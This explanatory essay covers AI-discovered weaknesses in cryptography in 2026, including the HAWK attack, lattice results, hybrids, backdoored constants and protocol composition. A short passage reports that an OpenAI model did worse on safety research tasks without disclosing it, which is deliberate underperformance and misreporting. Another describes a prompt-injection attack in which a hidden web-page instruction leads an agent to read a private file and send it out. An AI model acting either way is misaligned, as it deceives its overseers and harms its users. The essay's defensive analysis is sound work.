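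The attack reduced the expected work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), Mythos recovered working signing keys for two challenge public keys within a few hours on one server, and another team attacked HAWK by a different route with GPT-5.6. The versions meant for real use remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security but reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction, and its designers withdrew it.

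Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously. This is a fair point, since competitions exist to find such weaknesses before anybody depends on a scheme. An attack that took an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, an earlier candidate. The cryptographer Matthew Green stresses in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the attack on HAWK needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If so, other schemes that experts have studied for only a few years may have similar weaknesses.

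A proof that relies on HAWK remains correct after the attack, but its assumption now holds only for larger keys. Easily generated designs make this problem worse if they all use the same few primitives, because an attack on one signature scheme can break every protocol built around it at once.

### The lattice results and the undisclosed ones

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model found. The main result is a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two NIST standards, ML-KEM for setting up shared keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use structured lattices, in which the numbers come in blocks that follow a pattern. The pattern makes the schemes faster but gives an attacker something to exploit.

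The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, had seen the papers two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time. Leaving out smaller factors, it is

n^(c log n)

where n is the size of a block and c depends on the number of blocks. This grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n, so the attack must eventually beat the older ones as n increases. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n fixed at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which makes c larger.

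The number of operations depends heavily on c. With n = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2^(64c). If c were 1, the attack would take 2^64 operations, which is few enough to worry about. But the panel estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need much less computation and are already far from feasible. The panel expects somebody to improve the new attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever make the standards easier to break.

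Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the case for them. FrodoKEM, the scheme Philipp's agents implemented in SPARK, uses unstructured lattices. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), Anthropic still ranks ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms available, but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

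A separate set of discoveries affects cryptography that is already in wide use. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings about "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider the findings an "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics (Anthropic, 2026). These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

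Nobody has named the affected systems. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the companies and the government haven't revealed whether the findings break those systems or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The advice to move to post-quantum algorithms suggests that older public-key systems are involved, but that is a guess. For now, some published security proofs probably rely on an assumption that a few people know is weaker than everyone else believes.

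### Hybrids

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. For example, Alice and Bob can run two key exchanges and mix the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Atsign, an identity company, pairs ML-KEM with X25519, an elliptic-curve method, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

The mixing needs care. Suppose Alice sends Bob two ciphertexts, c1 and c2, which deliver the keys K1 and K2, and both sides use K1 ⊕ K2 as the session key. An eavesdropper who can break only one scheme learns nothing about the result. But an active attacker who can break the first scheme can do this:

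1. He records c1 and c2 and recovers K1 from c1.
2. He opens a new session with Bob, sending the recorded c2 and a new ciphertext that delivers a key K1′ of his own choice.
3. Bob's session key is now K1′ ⊕ K2. If the attacker gets hold of it, he removes K1′ and has K2.
4. He computes K1 ⊕ K2 and reads the recorded session.

Security games for key exchange usually let the attacker steal the keys of other sessions, so this counts as a break. The remedy is to hash everything together:

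K = H(K1 ‖ K2 ‖ c1 ‖ c2)

An attacker who steals the new session's key then learns nothing about the old key. A generator might well use XOR instead, because it takes less computation, unless its specification includes stolen session keys.

A hybrid's security also depends on how different its parts are. A large quantum computer would break X25519, and the pair would then depend on ML-KEM alone. For signatures, NIST already has SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions instead of lattices, but the planned alternative for key exchange is still unfinished, which Bureaucracy Times criticizes in *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). CIRG wants NIST to prioritize standards based on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

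### Replaceable algorithms

CIRG's other main recommendation is to build systems in which people can replace a broken scheme quickly, which is called cryptographic agility. This requires the two sides to negotiate, with Alice listing the schemes she supports and Bob picking one.

The negotiation gives the attacker a new target. If Alice offers a strong scheme and an old weak one, he can delete the strong one from her list before it reaches Bob. Bob then picks the weak scheme, and the attacker breaks it. Logjam, a 2015 attack on TLS, worked this way. Both sides checked a summary of their messages at the end, but they protected the summary with a key from the weak exchange, so an attacker who broke that exchange in time could forge it. In TLS 1.3, the server signs the whole exchange with its long-term key, including Alice's original list, so Alice would notice the change.

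A generated protocol needs a negotiation step, which APG and the other early generators couldn't produce. Its formal model also has to let the attacker break the weakest scheme that either side still accepts, because a proof that covers only the strong scheme would miss the Logjam attack.

When an assumption fails, an agent can help by putting a different scheme into the protocol and redoing the proof, perhaps within a day. Installing the new version takes much longer. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, until the end of 2031 for signatures and until 2035 for everything else, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Installation is slow partly because many applications and devices contain their own cryptographic code, and somebody has to update each of them separately. NIST now plans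 to retire the older algorithms sooner but hasn't given new dates.

### More designs than people can review

Alongside the HAWK result, Anthropic published an attack on a version of AES shortened from 10 rounds to 7. The attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it, and the only way to check it is to follow the argument. Mythos found the attack in about a week. Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn the subject first, but the model had needed only a few prompts, most of them telling it to aim higher.

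The HAWK attack was far easier to check than the AES result because anybody can run the code and see whether it finds the key. A claim that a protocol is secure is more like the AES result, because no test run can confirm it.

Green expects this kind of checking to limit progress for some time, even with machine-checked proofs. In a comment on his post, an applied cryptographer worries about papers that combine parts of two protocols, prove the result secure and add a fast implementation. Such work has been worth publishing because the details are hard to get right. If a model can do it in a few hours, conferences could receive more good papers than anyone can review.

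Paper submissions have already risen across science. The preprint server arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. On October 1 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, and called this a stopgap in response to AI. It still received 42,152 papers that month. These figures cover every subject, so they don't show how quickly the number of new protocols is growing.

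Spitters needed two months for the 172 constructions in CatCrypt. If, as a rough estimate, an independent expert needed two days to compare each specification with its source, the audit would take 344 working days, or about a year and a half.

Standards bodies could use formal analysis to filter proposed protocols, but few require it. NIST told entrants to its first post-quantum competition that it would consider security proofs but didn't require them. The group that maintains TLS has a panel of experts who advise it on which changes need formal analysis. ISO/IEC 29128, published in 2011, ranked evidence about a protocol in four levels, from an informal argument to a proof by a tool that covers an unlimited number of sessions, but a committee still has to decide which level to require.

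It now seems practical for a committee to adopt a stricter rule and consider a protocol only if it comes with a machine-checked proof, evidence that honest parties can complete it, and weakened variants that fail as expected. Software can check all of this, so reviewers would only need to judge the goals, the attacker's powers and the assumptions. The committee would also need to limit entries, because someone could use a generator to submit hundreds of designs that pass, so it should require each new design to do something that no existing standard can.

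Reviewers can also use models to look for attacks, as the discovery of the HAWK attack shows. A failed search is useful evidence only if people know how thorough it was. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break, what the models tried and how much effort went into the search.

### Weaknesses that a designer hides

The discussion so far has assumed an honest designer. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, shows what a dishonest one can do. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it holds a secret number r, outputs all but 16 bits of the first coordinate of rQ, and computes its next secret number from rP.

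The standard listed P and Q without explaining how anybody had chosen Q. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two researchers at Microsoft, pointed out that whoever chose the points could know a number e for which P = eQ. That person can take an output, try the 65,536 possible values of the missing bits until they find rQ, and compute

e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute every later output. That can break a protocol. In Lowe's repaired protocol, for example, E could open a session with Bob under his own name, learn one of Bob's nonces and predict the next. He could then pose as Alice without reading the message that contains Nb.

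Documents leaked in 2013 led to reports that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The network company Juniper had used the same generator in its firewalls with a different Q. Somebody broke into Juniper's systems and replaced that Q with another. Changing this constant alone would have let them decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers.

In a 2007 mathematical proof, Daniel Brown and Kristian Gjøsteen argued that Dual_EC_DRBG was suitable for generating nonces and keys if certain problems were hard, but their argument treats Q as a random point. That assumption fails if somebody chose Q in order to know e, and examining Q doesn't reveal whether they did.

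The elliptic curves in a US standard from 2000 raised a similar suspicion. The NSA supplied each curve with a "seed", and anybody could hash the seed to check that the curve came from it. This prevented the NSA from choosing a curve directly. But it could have tried millions of seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw that only the agency knew about, and it never explained where the seeds came from. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reproduced the result. A deliberate search is now much less plausible, though the finding can't rule out that somebody ran the program many times and kept the output they liked.

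A proof rules out a hidden weakness if the weakness would violate a stated goal in the model. If somebody leaves Bob's name out of message 2 on purpose, Tamarin finds Lowe's attack just as it would after an honest mistake. A dishonest designer will therefore look for weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover.

| Hiding place | Does a proof of the design exclude it? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A missing field or check | Yes, if a goal depends on it | The list of goals |
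| A goal that is missing or too weak | No | The specification |
| A constant with a secret property | Only if the proof holds for every value, or for this one | How the designer chose it |
| A nonce that carries a secret | No | Where the code gets its random numbers |
| Running time that depends on a key | No | The compiled program |

The nonce is a particularly good place to hide stolen data. A dishonest programmer could encrypt part of Alice's secret key so that only he can read it, and send the result as Na. It looks random to everyone else, and the protocol works normally. A proof of the design doesn't apply to this program, because the model assumes that nonces are new random values. A tool like AutoTam, which builds its model from the code, would show that Na doesn't come from the random number generator.

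The designer may also be a model. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A model that designs protocols therefore shouldn't set their goals or constants without review. A sensible rule is to reject any constant that doesn't come from a public procedure fixed in advance.

### When two safe protocols meet

Proofs normally cover one protocol at a time. Two protocols that are each secure can become insecure if they share a key, and APG's shared-key protocol provides an easy example:

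1. A → B: Na, A
2. B → A: {Na, Nb, A}K
3. A → B: Nb

Suppose a different team adds a way for Alice to test that Bob still has K. She sends a random value encrypted under K, and Bob decrypts it and sends it back. Only Bob answers these tests, so the test is a reasonable check that he is there when used on its own. But if both protocols are running, the attacker can start APG's protocol as Alice, receive message 2 and send the ciphertext back to Bob as a test. Bob decrypts it and returns Nb, which the attacker sends as message 3. Bob now believes that Alice is present.

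The protocols are safe to use together if each encrypted message includes the name of its protocol, because Bob's test program would then reject message 2. Using separate keys for each protocol would also work.

AI agents create many new combinations of this kind. They use protocols such as MCP, which connects an agent to tools, and A2A, through which agents delegate work to each other. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a known attack on an agent that has one tool for fetching web pages and another for reading files. A user asks the agent to summarize a page that contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, reads a private file and uses the web tool to send the contents to the attacker. The attack works even though every message has the right format and each tool does what it should.

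The AgentThread system uses a language model to help turn the text of a protocol standard into a formal model, searches for violations and, where possible, replays them against real software. It assumes an attacker who has the usual Dolev–Yao powers and can also plant instructions in web pages, tool results or messages from other agents. If a sentence in the standard has two readings, the search tries both.

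Across five agent protocols, Zheng and colleagues found 35 problems in the specifications and supported them with 80 tests on real software. When they modeled protocols working together, they found 30 more failures that don't occur in any single protocol. Not all of these problems and failures are violations. A failure counts as one only if the standard says that software "must" prevent it, and many of the checks concern recommendations, or protections that the standards never mention.

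Their most useful finding is that none of the five protocols specifies who must enforce security when it is used with another. In the example, one tool controls access to the network, another reads the file, the agent's software chooses the tools and the user interface may ask for consent, but none of them is responsible for ensuring that text from a web page can't authorise sending a private file. A better proof of MCP alone wouldn't fix this, because the rule has to cover the whole combination and someone has to be in charge of enforcing it.

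### Protocols that agents invent

Agents may also invent protocols as they work. In a 2024 demonstration of a system called Agora, language-model agents wrote their own message formats for frequent tasks and the code to handle them. These formats aren't security protocols, but an agent that needs to prove who sent a request could also invent a way to do that.

In an early experiment at Google in 2016, Martín Abadi, one of the creators of BAN logic, and David Andersen trained three neural networks named Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice had to encrypt a 16-bit message with a 16-bit key, Bob had to recover it with the same key, and Eve had to recover it without the key. The networks learned together, and Alice and Bob were rewarded when Bob succeeded and Eve did no better than guessing. In successful runs, Bob made almost no errors, while Eve got more than seven of the 16 bits wrong on average, close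 to the eight expected from random guessing.

The key was as long as the message and changed every time, so the networks could have reached perfect secrecy by XORing the key with the message. They found a more complicated method instead, and nobody had a proof that it was secure. Eve's failure shows only that one kind of neural network, with limited training, couldn't break it. The quality of the design depended on the strength of the opponent it trained against. In 2018, another team strengthened the attacking network by letting it choose messages, and Alice and Bob then learned the XOR method.

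Agents should use an existing protocol such as TLS for identity and secrecy, and invent only the messages that go inside it. If they need a new security protocol, they should send the design to an automated checker and then to a person before using it. That would be slow compared with the rest of an agent's work, but most agents should never need it.

### Do cheap proofs favour defenders?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, is more optimistic. He argues that AI-written proofs can give defenders the advantage because a proof covers every input. Without one, a defender has to remove every mistake while an attacker needs to find only one, so better tools for finding mistakes seem to help the attacker. If a proof shows that a program can't read outside an array, an attacker's model won't find an input that makes it do so, however long it searches. Only a few projects could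 afford such proofs when experts wrote them by hand, but many more can if agents write them.

The argument is strongest for ordinary software mistakes, which are what most attackers exploit. John Strand, who runs a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers very rarely attack the cryptography itself, even when it is bad, and go after the implementation instead. He considers AI's skill at finding implementation flaws a much more immediate concern than its mathematical discoveries. A proof that rules out bugs like Heartbleed directly addresses that threat, at least for new software, but older programs without proofs will remain exposed for years.

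Defenders don't have the same advantage with hardness assumptions, because nobody can currently prove them. They have to find the weakness first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, and have a replacement ready.

Buterin's argument also depends on a complete definition of security. An attacker can still do harm that the theorem doesn't cover, as with the Facebook attachment that decrypted to two different files. Once people understood that problem, they could state the missing property and test other protocols for it automatically. Proofs that are easy to produce make this testing much faster, but only after somebody has noticed that a property is missing.
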